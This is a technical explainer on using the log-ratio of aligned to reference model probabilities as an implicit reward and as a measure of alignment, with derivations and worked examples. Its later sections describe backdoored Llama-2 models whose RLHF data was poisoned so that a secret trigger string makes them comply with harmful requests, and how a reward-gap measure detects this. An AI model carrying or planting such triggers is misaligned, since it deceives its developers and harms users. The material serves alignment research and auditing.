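# The log-ratio of aligned to reference model probabilities as a measure of alignment

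## What is the log-ratio, and why read it as a sign of alignment?

The log-ratio measures how much finetuning changed the probability that a language model gives to a response. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the finetuned model's probability to that of an earlier version of the model. A positive value means that finetuning made the response more likely, and a negative value means that it made the response less likely. Much finetuning aims at alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, so some researchers read the log-ratio as a sign of whether that training worked on a given prompt.

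### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these next-token probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and with $\pi$ as the usual letter for a model, this gives

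$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.1 as the first token of its reply, and gives "refuse" a probability of 0.2 after "I". The reply "I refuse" has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, leaving out the special token that ends a response. The product shrinks quickly as replies get longer. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so software adds the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which gives −69.3.

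One can feed the model any text, even an answer it would almost never write itself, and read off the probability of each token.

### From base model to aligned model

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting network, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

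Supervised finetuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer. Developers collect prompts with good example responses and train the model to predict the tokens of those responses, using the same training objective as before.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train an explicit reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score can make its responses repetitive or nonsensical.

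*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its loss falls as the log-ratio of the preferred response rises relative to that of the rejected one. The log-ratio replaces the reward model's score, so Rafailov and colleagues treat it, multiplied by a constant, as an implicit reward.

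Real training runs apply these methods in sequence. Lambert describes the open recipe for Tülu 3, a family of models from 2024, which used about a million examples for SFT, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. A model trained this way has several earlier versions, and "the model it started from" could mean any of them. The reference model is the one whose probability goes in the denominator. Ideally, it is the model that the training under study directly started from. For DPO that is usually the SFT model, but other work uses the base model.

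### The definition, with an example

Write $\pi$ for the aligned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The log-ratio of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The unit of the log-ratio is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A response that becomes twice as likely scores +0.69 nats, one that becomes ten times as likely scores +2.30, and one that becomes one-tenth as likely scores −2.30.

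Now take a harmful request and suppose, for illustration, that the two models give these probabilities:

| Response | Reference model | Aligned model | Ratio | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 | +3.40 |
| A harmful answer | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Everything else | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.80 |

Training made the refusal thirty times as likely as before and the harmful answer a quarter as likely. The reward gap is the log-ratio of the better response minus that of the worse one, here 3.40 − (−1.39) = 4.79 nats. The refusal was a tenth as likely as the harmful answer under the reference model and is twelve times as likely under the aligned model, so the odds rose by a factor of 120, whose natural logarithm is 4.79.

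A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of token-level log-ratios, each computed for one token given the text before it. Suppose the refusal in the table is "I refuse", and the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.75 and then "refuse" a probability of 0.8, while the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.2. The token-level log-ratios are log(0.75/0.1) = 2.01 and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which add up to the 3.40 in the table.

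Log-ratios also add across training stages. Suppose the reference in the table is a base model, and SFT alone raised the refusal's probability from 0.02 to 0.30. Measured against the SFT model, the final model's log-ratio for the refusal is only 0.69. The other 2.71 nats come from SFT. Because the value depends on the reference, a log-ratio means very little unless the reference is named.

Averaging the log-ratio over responses drawn from the aligned model gives the KL divergence between the two models, which the penalty in RLHF usually limits. If "everything else" counts as a single response, the average for the table is 0.60 × 3.40 − 0.05 × 1.39 − 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 1.69 nats. This average is never negative, and it measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction. If the labels in the first two rows were swapped, so that training raised the harmful answer from 0.02 to 0.60 and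 lowered the refusal from 0.20 to 0.05, the KL divergence would still be 1.69, but the reward gap would change from 4.79 to −4.79.

The same difference shows up in real models. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Histograms of token-level KL divergence looked nearly identical whether the base or the trained model had written the text. But histograms of the signed token-level log-ratio had two distinct tails, one of tokens the trained model favoured and one of tokens the base model favoured.

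### From a measure of change to a measure of alignment

DPO's loss includes the log-ratio by design, so it is natural to call the log-ratio a reward there. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends this reading to every kind of finetuning. It argues that one can treat any finetuned model as if its training had maximised a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and that the log-ratio is that reward. The paper also calls the log-ratio the "behavior delta", the part of the model's behaviour that finetuning added.

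They took the delta, which is the difference in log-probabilities between a small finetuned model and its base model, and added it to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. Averaged over three model families and two sets of prompts, the combination closed nearly 70 percent of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large finetuned models, as judged by GPT-4. The combination got its facts from the large base model and its habit of answering the question from the delta. This is decent evidence that the log-ratio captures what finetuning taught, but it doesn't show that what finetuning taught was good.

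Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) connected implicit rewards to alignment in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, a study of prompts that get around a model's safety training. They write that these rewards "serve as a measure of the effectiveness of alignment", showing how far the model's behaviour matches what its developers expected. They add that this interpretation applies to any model finetuned from the reference model.

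A model finetuned on abusive text also has an implicit reward, and abuse scores highly on it, so the log-ratio alone can't distinguish good training from bad. That requires someone to judge which responses are better. Xie and colleagues include this judgement in ReGap, the reward gap in the example above, which takes a harmless and a harmful response to the same prompt and subtracts the implicit reward of the harmful one from that of the harmless one. They treat a value near or below zero as a sign that alignment failed on that prompt. The claim about alignment therefore depends on the log-ratio, a label for which response is better, and the assumption that the "as if" reward resembles the one the developers intended.

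### What the measure needs, and why it appeals

To compute the log-ratio, we run each model once over the prompt and response, sum the log-probabilities it assigns to the response tokens, and subtract the reference model's total from the aligned model's. This takes little compute and doesn't require looking inside either network. Lambert's sample code for estimating KL divergence does the calculation in a few lines.

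Computing the log-ratio requires token probabilities from both models, which rules out a chat service that returns only text. The measure suits developers, and outsiders who study models whose weights and starting point are both public. Some related comparisons need slightly more information. The KL divergence at a single position, for example, requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, or at least the most likely ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes an approximation from the top 20.

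The log-ratio is computed from only the two models being compared, so nobody has to train a judge. Xie and colleagues point out that alignment is typically opaque and has several phases, so the reward behind it is inaccessible to anyone who wants to check it. After SFT or DPO, there may be no explicit reward model. Another language model could grade the responses, but such graders have their own biases. Lambert notes that GPT-4, for example, is known to favour longer answers and answers that resemble its own.

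It also gives a number for each prompt, whereas a benchmark usually gives one average. An auditor can sort thousands of prompts by reward gap and read those with the lowest gaps first.

Dividing by the reference also matters here because the aligned model's probability alone doesn't show whether training made an answer more or less likely. Suppose an aligned model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.05. If the reference gave it 0.20, training made the answer less likely. If the reference gave it 0.001, training made the answer fifty times as likely, for a log-ratio of +3.91. However, the log-ratio measures only change, and a model can improve a great deal and still behave badly.

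### Three uses

Researchers put the log-ratio to work in three ways, which differ in what the investigator has to know beforehand.

Testing a prompt requires the most from the investigator, who must supply the prompt, a better response and a worse one, then check whether training favoured the better response for that prompt. Xie and colleagues propose this use and tried it on models with a planted, hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.

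Token-level log-ratios can help locate a change within a single response. *From r to Q* (2024) compared a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to its SFT reference model. The researchers altered a summary so that it named a higher position and a higher salary than the original, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The tokens of the false statements stood out, while the rest kept similar values, even though DPO training had used only judgments of whole responses. The paper presents this as a qualitative demonstration, and one altered summary cannot show how often it happens.

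An investigator who does not know what a model was trained to do can use the log-ratio to search for the objective. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a finetuned model and its base model over ordinary text, such as web pages, and record which possible next tokens finetuning boosted most at each position. Then they count which tokens recur. A model finetuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a raised probability even in passages unrelated to food. They subtract logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, but this ranks the tokens identically because a logit difference and a token-level log-ratio differ only by a constant at any one position. The two models must share a tokenizer, meaning that they cut text into the same tokens, but the investigator needs no labelled pair of responses and no guess about what the training was for.

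## When does the log-ratio equal the reward a model was trained on?

The log-ratio equals the reward, up to a scale factor and a constant that depends on the prompt, when training reaches the maximum of the reward minus a penalty for distance from the reference model. RLHF tries to maximise this objective and DPO's loss is derived from it, so the equality is a fair approximation for some real models. For others, the log-ratio may be called an "implicit reward", but it doesn't approximate a reward they were trained on.

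### From the objective to the log-ratio

Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses to the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the penalty, and the positive number $\beta$ sets its strength. With a larger $\beta$, the model must gain more reward to offset the same move away from the reference.

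Rafailov and colleagues give the solution in full. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the model's own responses, so the objective is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into something to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

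The denominator on the right is not a probability distribution, because its values over all possible responses need not sum to 1. Call their sum $Z(x)$. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Training cannot change $\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and $\beta$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

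Taking logarithms and moving the reference model's term to the left gives the log-ratio:

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

This equation is the source of the name "implicit reward". The log-ratio is the reward divided by $\beta$, minus the prompt constant $\log Z(x)$. The constant is out of reach in practice, since the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it drops out when we subtract the equation for a worse response $y^-$ from the one for a better response $y^+$ and multiply by $\beta$:

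$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

The bracketed term is the difference in reward. DPO also relies on $Z(x)$ canceling. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the rater has a 73 percent chance of picking it. Because only differences matter, DPO can replace rewards with log-ratios without computing $Z(x)$.

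The factor $\beta$ does not cancel, and it cannot be determined from the two models alone. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At the optimum, a reward difference of 1 produces a log-ratio gap of 10 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 2 nats when it is 0.5. A larger gap in one model than in another may therefore reflect only a weaker penalty. Within one model trained with a single $\beta$, gaps on different prompts share a scale.

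### Why raw log-ratios don't compare across prompts

Take two prompts, each with one good answer that earns a reward of 1 and one bad answer that earns 0, and set $\beta$ to 1. On prompt A, the reference model already gives the good answer a probability of 0.9. On prompt B, it gives the good answer only 0.1. The formula for the optimum yields these values:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
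| Good answer, reference model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Prompt constant $\log Z(x)$ | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Good answer, aligned model | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Log-ratio of the good answer | +0.07 | +0.84 |
| Log-ratio of the bad answer | −0.93 | −0.16 |
| Reward gap | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reward and the reward gap are the same on both prompts, but the good answer's log-ratio is about thirteen times as large on prompt B because prompt A's starting probability of 0.9 can't rise much. Sorting prompts by this log-ratio would put B far ahead of A, even though the aligned model still gives the bad answer 77 percent of the time on B and only 4 percent on A.

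Zero is not a neutral point on this scale either, so a response with a slightly negative log-ratio may have earned an ordinary reward. *From r to Q* points out that the log-ratio, averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive. On prompt A that average is 0.9 × 0.07 − 0.1 × 0.93, or about −0.03.

Better measurement would not recover the missing constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the optimal model nor the predicted preferences. If a reward model scored every answer to tax questions five points lower, training to the optimum would produce the same language model, so no comparison of models could detect the deduction. Of all the rewards that differ only in such prompt terms, exactly one equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio, and choosing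 that one is a convention.

### What has to be true of the training

The derivation needs four things:

- Training reached the optimum of the penalised objective.
- The KL penalty measured distance from this reference model and no other.
- Both models give the responses in question a non-zero probability.
- The prompt is one on which training acted.

Real training probably never reaches the exact optimum that the equality requires. The derivation lets $\pi$ be any distribution, but a network can represent only some distributions, and developers stop training after a limited number of steps. Rafailov and colleagues' experiments include a case where training fell short. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the known reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, earned less reward than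 DPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. A model at the optimum earns the most reward possible at its KL divergence, so PPO had not reached the optimum, and the log-ratios of its models could not have matched the reward exactly. SFT has neither a reward nor a KL penalty, so only the "as if" reading applies to it.

The reference model also has to be the one that RLHF penalised distance from. If that was an SFT model, a log-ratio against the base model also includes whatever SFT changed.

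The requirement of non-zero probability matters in practice, even though language models give every token some probability, however small. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) computed log-ratios for every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The raw values were large for junk tokens that neither model would ever output. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9 nats. Reinforcement learning will hardly ever sample such a token, so its log-ratio is mostly a side effect of changes elsewhere.

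To correct for this, Christian and colleagues multiply each token's log-ratio by the average of its probabilities under the two models. A token that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 then scores 0.44, and the junk token scores almost zero. When they finetuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority, the weighted score recovered those words better than the other scores they tested. However, the weighted score measures how much behaviour visibly changed, which is no longer the quantity in the reward equation.

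The requirement about prompts arises because the proof finds the best distribution separately for each prompt in the training set and does not constrain the distribution for any other prompt. On other prompts, the log-ratio depends on how the network generalised. This is a problem for safety testing, because adversarial prompts are often ones the developers never thought to train on.

### The reward of a single token

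So far a response has counted as one choice. *From r to Q* redoes the derivation for a model that chooses one token at a time, and for single tokens the answer is different. Let $V(s)$ be the value of the text so far, which is roughly the reward that the optimal model can still expect from there, less the penalty. If adding token $a$ turns the text $s$ into $s'$, then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

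The token-level log-ratio is the token's own reward plus the change in expected future reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this sum an advantage.

Suppose a harmful request has three possible replies. The reference model starts with "No" or "Yes" equally often. After "No", it writes "thanks" (a refusal) or "problem" (an agreement) equally often. After "Yes", it always writes "sure". Only "No thanks" earns a reward, a single 1 given at the last token. With $\beta = 1$, the value is 0.36 at the start, 0.62 after "No" and 0 after "Yes".

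| Token | Its own reward | Token-level log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "No" at the start | 0 | +0.26 |
| "Yes" at the start | 0 | −0.36 |
| "thanks" after "No" | 1 | +0.38 |
| "problem" after "No" | 0 | −0.62 |

The token "No" receives no reward itself, but its log-ratio is positive because a refusal is still possible after it. The intermediate values cancel when the token log-ratios are summed over a whole response. The log-ratio of "No thanks" is therefore the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.36 (the prompt constant), which is 0.64.

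Many token-level reward schemes lead to the same trained model. For example, a scheme that gave 0.5 for "No", 0.5 for "thanks" and −0.5 for "problem" would produce exactly the log-ratios in the table. A high token-level log-ratio therefore shows that the token was a good choice given the preceding text, under the trained model's implicit reward, but the developers may not have rewarded that token itself.

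### When the log-ratio is the only form that works

The derivation starts from a KL penalty, and a sceptic may ask why anyone should accept that starting point. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, reach the log-ratio from another direction. They ask which reward formula makes training on preference pairs end at a given target model $\pi^*$. Their setting has preferred responses drawn from the reference model and rejected responses drawn from some worse model $\pi_l$. They prove that $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a constant, is the only formula that works if

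$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)}=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

The step from the worse model to the reference has to change the log-probabilities of all responses in the same proportions as the step from the reference to the target. The proof also assumes that every response has a non-zero probability and that the preference data cover all possible responses, which no real dataset does.

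Won and colleagues checked the theorem on small artificial distributions built to satisfy the condition. Training with the log-ratio came closer to the target than training with any of four other objectives. This confirms the algebra but does not show how often real data meet the condition. They also examined real instruction-following datasets and argue that the preferences there are better described as a record of the change needed than as a direct record of the target model's probabilities. If the preferences did record those probabilities directly, the better reward formula would be the plain log-probability, without a reference model.

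The result is a reason to train with the log-ratio when the data have this structure, but it does not justify interpreting the log-ratio as a reward in a model trained by other means.

### Is the identity empty?

Every model $\pi$ is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratio, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum turns the exponential into $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference probabilities then cancel and $Z(x)$ equals 1, so the optimal model is $\pi$ itself.

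Mitchell and colleagues use this identity to extend the idea of an implicit reward to all finetuned models. Christian and colleagues state it for any two models under mild conditions, then apply it to Gemma and Llama, neither of which was trained from the other. The identity also holds for a copy of the reference model with random noise added to its weights. *From r to Q* proves a related result, that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, and warns that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

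This is a serious problem for the claim by Xie and colleagues that implicit rewards measure how effective alignment was. Every model maximises its own implicit reward, so this property cannot distinguish well-aligned models from the rest. Unless the conditions on training hold, saying that a model maximises its implicit reward only restates what its probabilities are.

The reward gap tests a model against labelled pairs, and a model can fail this test because the gap can be negative. The gap is positive exactly when training raised the odds of the better response relative to the worse one, whatever $\beta$ was and whether or not training reached an optimum. The objection therefore does not rule out the reward gap, though the gap means less than its name suggests.

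If the conditions don't hold, the log-ratio can't be read as the developers' reward. A negative gap may come from a reward that ranked the two responses wrongly, or from a sound reward and a training run that included no prompts of this kind. The developers would fix the first by changing the reward and the second by adding prompts, but they can't tell from the gap alone which to do.

### Tests against a known reward

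Researchers can also test experimentally whether the training reward can be recovered from a finished model. They can train a model on a known reward, try to reconstruct that reward from the model, and compare the two.

An early attempt to estimate the training reward from a model's activations gave mixed results. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained three small models to write positive film reviews, using rewards from a list of words that human raters had scored from −4 to +4. They then trained probes, simple predictors that take a network's internal activations as input, to estimate each word's reward. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true scores (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was between 0.02 and 0.09, and it was statistically significant for only one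 of the three models. One model's probe scored "precious" at −0.81, when the true value was 2.7.

The probes did much better on coarser questions. They got the sign right for 76 to 92 percent of words, and on models trained with DPO they separated positive from negative feedback at least 99.8 percent of the time. The DPO result is less impressive than it looks, since an untuned model's activations would probably also distinguish toxic from harmless text. More usefully, the probes were more accurate for words that the trained model wrote more often. This fits the requirement that training must have acted on the case in question, although Marks and colleagues studied activations and not log-ratios.

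Later work used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained models of 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a known toxicity reward. They then fitted a new reward that scored non-toxic outputs of the trained model above toxic outputs of the original model. In a toy version with sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", Kendall's tau was 0.40. In the larger experiments, the recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger.

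These accuracies were slightly higher than the true reward's, so the fitted reward is not a copy of the true reward. It probably did better because the researchers had already sorted the examples into toxic and non-toxic, so it could learn the difference from the sorting, with little information from the trained model's behaviour.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) reports the test most relevant to the log-ratio. The researchers trained versions of Llama-2-7B against each of five public reward models, starting from an SFT model that also served as the reference. For each prompt, they took one response from the trained model and several from the reference, then trained a separate network to score the trained model's response highest. The best possible scores for this task are the log-ratios plus a constant for each prompt. In effect, the network estimates the log-ratio from samples, without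 access to either model's probabilities.

The recovered scores matched the known rewards well, with Spearman rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreement on which of two responses was better in 84 to 88 percent of cases. Beigi and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the SFT model on the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred this copy's responses to those of the original trained model 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no overall preference.

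This is good evidence that the equation roughly holds when the reference is right and the training is a single run of penalised reinforcement learning. Still, between one pair in eight and one pair in six came out in the wrong order. The scoring network caused part of that error, since the correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.89 as the researchers increased the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs. Training that stopped short of the optimum may have caused another part, but the experiment does not separate the two. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that several different rewards can lead to the same model. None of these three studies compared the plain log-ratio, computed from the two models' probabilities, with the known reward.

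### The reward as used, biases included

Even a perfect recovery would return the reward used in training, which may not be the one the developers intended. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show in *BA-DPO* how much the two can differ. They took response pairs from a public preference dataset and ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated raters, most of them with a built-in preference for certain names, voted on the pairs. A model that initially used the names equally often gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96 after DPO.

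In log-ratio terms, that is a gap of 3.18 nats between two signatures that have nothing to do with quality. An auditor who found this gap would have read the implicit reward correctly, because the names did affect the votes.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the votes cannot reveal such a bias if all raters share it. Adding $c$ to the reward of every response with the favoured signature, and subtracting $c$ from every rater's bias towards it, leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. We can therefore infer from the votes that one rater is more biased than another, but not whether the signature makes a response better or everybody merely likes it. Moving $c$ from bias to reward multiplies the trained model's odds of producing the favoured signature by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $c$ at 1, that is a factor of 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

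Ferrara and colleagues add a separate term to the loss for the raters' bias, which removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift that DPO had caused. Someone must first name the suspect attribute and decide how often the model should show it, for instance as often as the reference model did or half the time. The authors call this "a normative decision", and the labels do not determine it.

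## How well does the reward gap pick out prompts on which alignment fails?

In experiments by Xie and colleagues, prompts with a low reward gap were usually the ones that drew a harmful answer from the model. But the design of both main experiments made a good result likely, and neither measures separately what the comparison with a reference model adds. The work is also old for this field. Xie and colleagues first posted it in June 2024, and both experiments used only models derived from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

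### The formula and its three parts

Misspecification, in the paper's sense, is a wrong ranking. Take a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y^+$ and $y^-$, where people judge $y^+$ to be the better one. The reward is misspecified at $x$ if it gives $y^-$ the higher score. To apply this test to the implicit reward, Xie and colleagues compute ReGap as

$$\Delta(x,y^+,y^-)=\big[\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)\big]-\big[\log\pi(y^-\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

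The paper treats a reward gap near or below zero as a sign of misspecification. If the gap is exactly zero, training has not changed the reference model's odds between the two responses, which is a failure if the developers meant to change them. What counts as near zero depends on the model, because a weaker KL penalty makes all of its gaps larger in magnitude. The paper sets no cut-off for "near" and includes only gaps below zero when counting failures.

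Xie and colleagues expect misspecification to be common because people disagree and make mistakes when they label preferences, and because a reward learned on some prompts may not carry over to others. They cite a benchmark on which explicit reward models correctly ranked fewer than 80 percent of pairs of subtly different responses. This result makes errors plausible in general, but it doesn't show where they occur in any particular aligned model.

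They use a gap rather than the raw log-ratio of the harmful response because the prompt constant cancels in the difference. They argue that this matters most when the prompt varies, as when an investigator compares a request with the same request plus some added text. If the added text raises the log-ratios of both the harmful answer and the refusal by 2 nats, the raw value for the harmful answer goes up, but training favours it over the refusal no more than before.

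The paper also splits the gap into three parts:

$$\Delta=\underbrace{-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)}_{\text{harmful response}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log\pi(y^+\mid x)}_{\text{harmless response}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}}_{\text{reference model}}.$$

The three parts of the 4.79-nat gap are 3.00, −0.51 and 2.30 nats for the refusal whose probability rose from 0.02 to 0.60 and the harmful answer whose probability fell from 0.20 to 0.05.

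The part for the harmful response grows as that response becomes less likely. Earlier research on adversarial prompts used this part alone and called it the "target loss". The part for the harmless response, a refusal, falls as that response becomes less likely. Together these two parts give the aligned model's log-odds, about 2.5 here, which describe how it behaves now. Only the last part involves the reference model. Xie and colleagues describe it as a regulariser, a term that keeps a search from pushing the other two to extremes. For someone auditing a model, it instead turns a measure of present behaviour into a measure of change from the reference model.

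### Five models with a hidden trigger

Testing whether low gaps go with harmful behaviour requires prompts on which a model is known to fail. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes suitable models, built for a contest in finding hidden triggers. The researchers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B with RLHF on a public harmlessness dataset after altering a quarter of it. In the altered quarter, a secret string, different for each model, followed the user's request, and the label marked the harmful response as preferred. They altered such a large share to make the triggers strong. Each model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when its string is present.

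Xie and colleagues took these five models, with Llama-2-7B as the reference. For each prompt they sampled a harmless response from the model without its trigger and a harmful response from the same model with its trigger. They then computed the reward gap of this pair after the plain prompt, after the prompt with another model's trigger, and after the prompt with the true trigger. Their summary figure is the misspecification rate. For a string $s$ and a set of prompts $\mathcal{X}$, it is the share of prompts on which the gap is negative once $s$ follows the prompt:

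$$\mathrm{MR}(s)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\mathbb{1}\big[\Delta(x\,\|\,s,\;y^+,y^-)<0\big].$$

The rates in the table below are averages over the five models. The last column gives a separate measurement that Rando and colleagues made for the contest, averaged here over the same models. They trained an explicit reward model on the untampered data and used it to score the responses each model generated, with higher scores for safer responses.

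| Text after the prompt | Misspecification rate | Explicit reward of the model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 20% | 2.5 |
| A wrong string | about 40% | 0.8 |
| The true trigger | nearly 99% | −7.3 |

The two measures put the three conditions in the same order, which is useful support because the explicit reward model uses no log-ratios and scores the models' responses. It also helps explain the 40 percent, since irrelevant strings make these models somewhat less safe. The match is loose, though, because the wrong strings were other models' triggers in one case and random strings in the other. If both papers number the models in the same way, the measures may also disagree about individual models. Xie and colleagues report that their third model was especially sensitive to wrong triggers, with misspecification rates above 50 percent, while random strings lowered the explicit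 reward most for the contest's first model.

### Why the true trigger had to score badly

The figure of 99 percent owes a lot to how Xie and colleagues chose the responses. They drew the harmful response from the very distribution whose probability they then measured. Write $q$ for the aligned model's distribution over responses when the trigger is present, $q_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's distribution on the same prompt, and $p$ for the aligned model's distribution without the trigger. The harmful response comes from $q$, so its average log-ratio is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})$, which cannot be negative whatever the training was. The harmless response comes from $p$. Subtracting one average from the other gives

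$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the trigger changed nothing, $p$ would equal $q$ and the average gap would be zero. The more the trigger changes the model's responses, whether or not the changes are harmful, the larger the middle term becomes and the further the average falls below zero.

A harmless trigger would therefore produce the same result. Suppose a string makes a model answer in rhyme, and the probabilities are these:

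| Response | Reference model, with or without the string | Aligned model, no string | Aligned model, string present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain answer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| A rhymed answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

An experimenter who follows the same procedure samples the plain answer as $y^+$ and the rhymed one as $y^-$. With the string present, the gap is log(0.01/0.50) − log(0.60/0.01), or about −8.0 nats. This correctly reflects that training taught the model to rhyme after the string, but rhyming counts as a failure only because the experimenter decided to call it one.

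ReGap does not stay positive in the backdoor test, which confirms that it responds to a behaviour that training tied to a string. Any useful measure would have to pass this test. But sampling the harmful responses required knowing the trigger, so the test doesn't show that the gap can find an unknown one. Contestants in the original competition had to find unknown triggers, with some 32,000 possible tokens at each position of the string. The two best teams began by comparing how far training had moved each token's internal representation in the different models, a method that doesn't use the reward gap.

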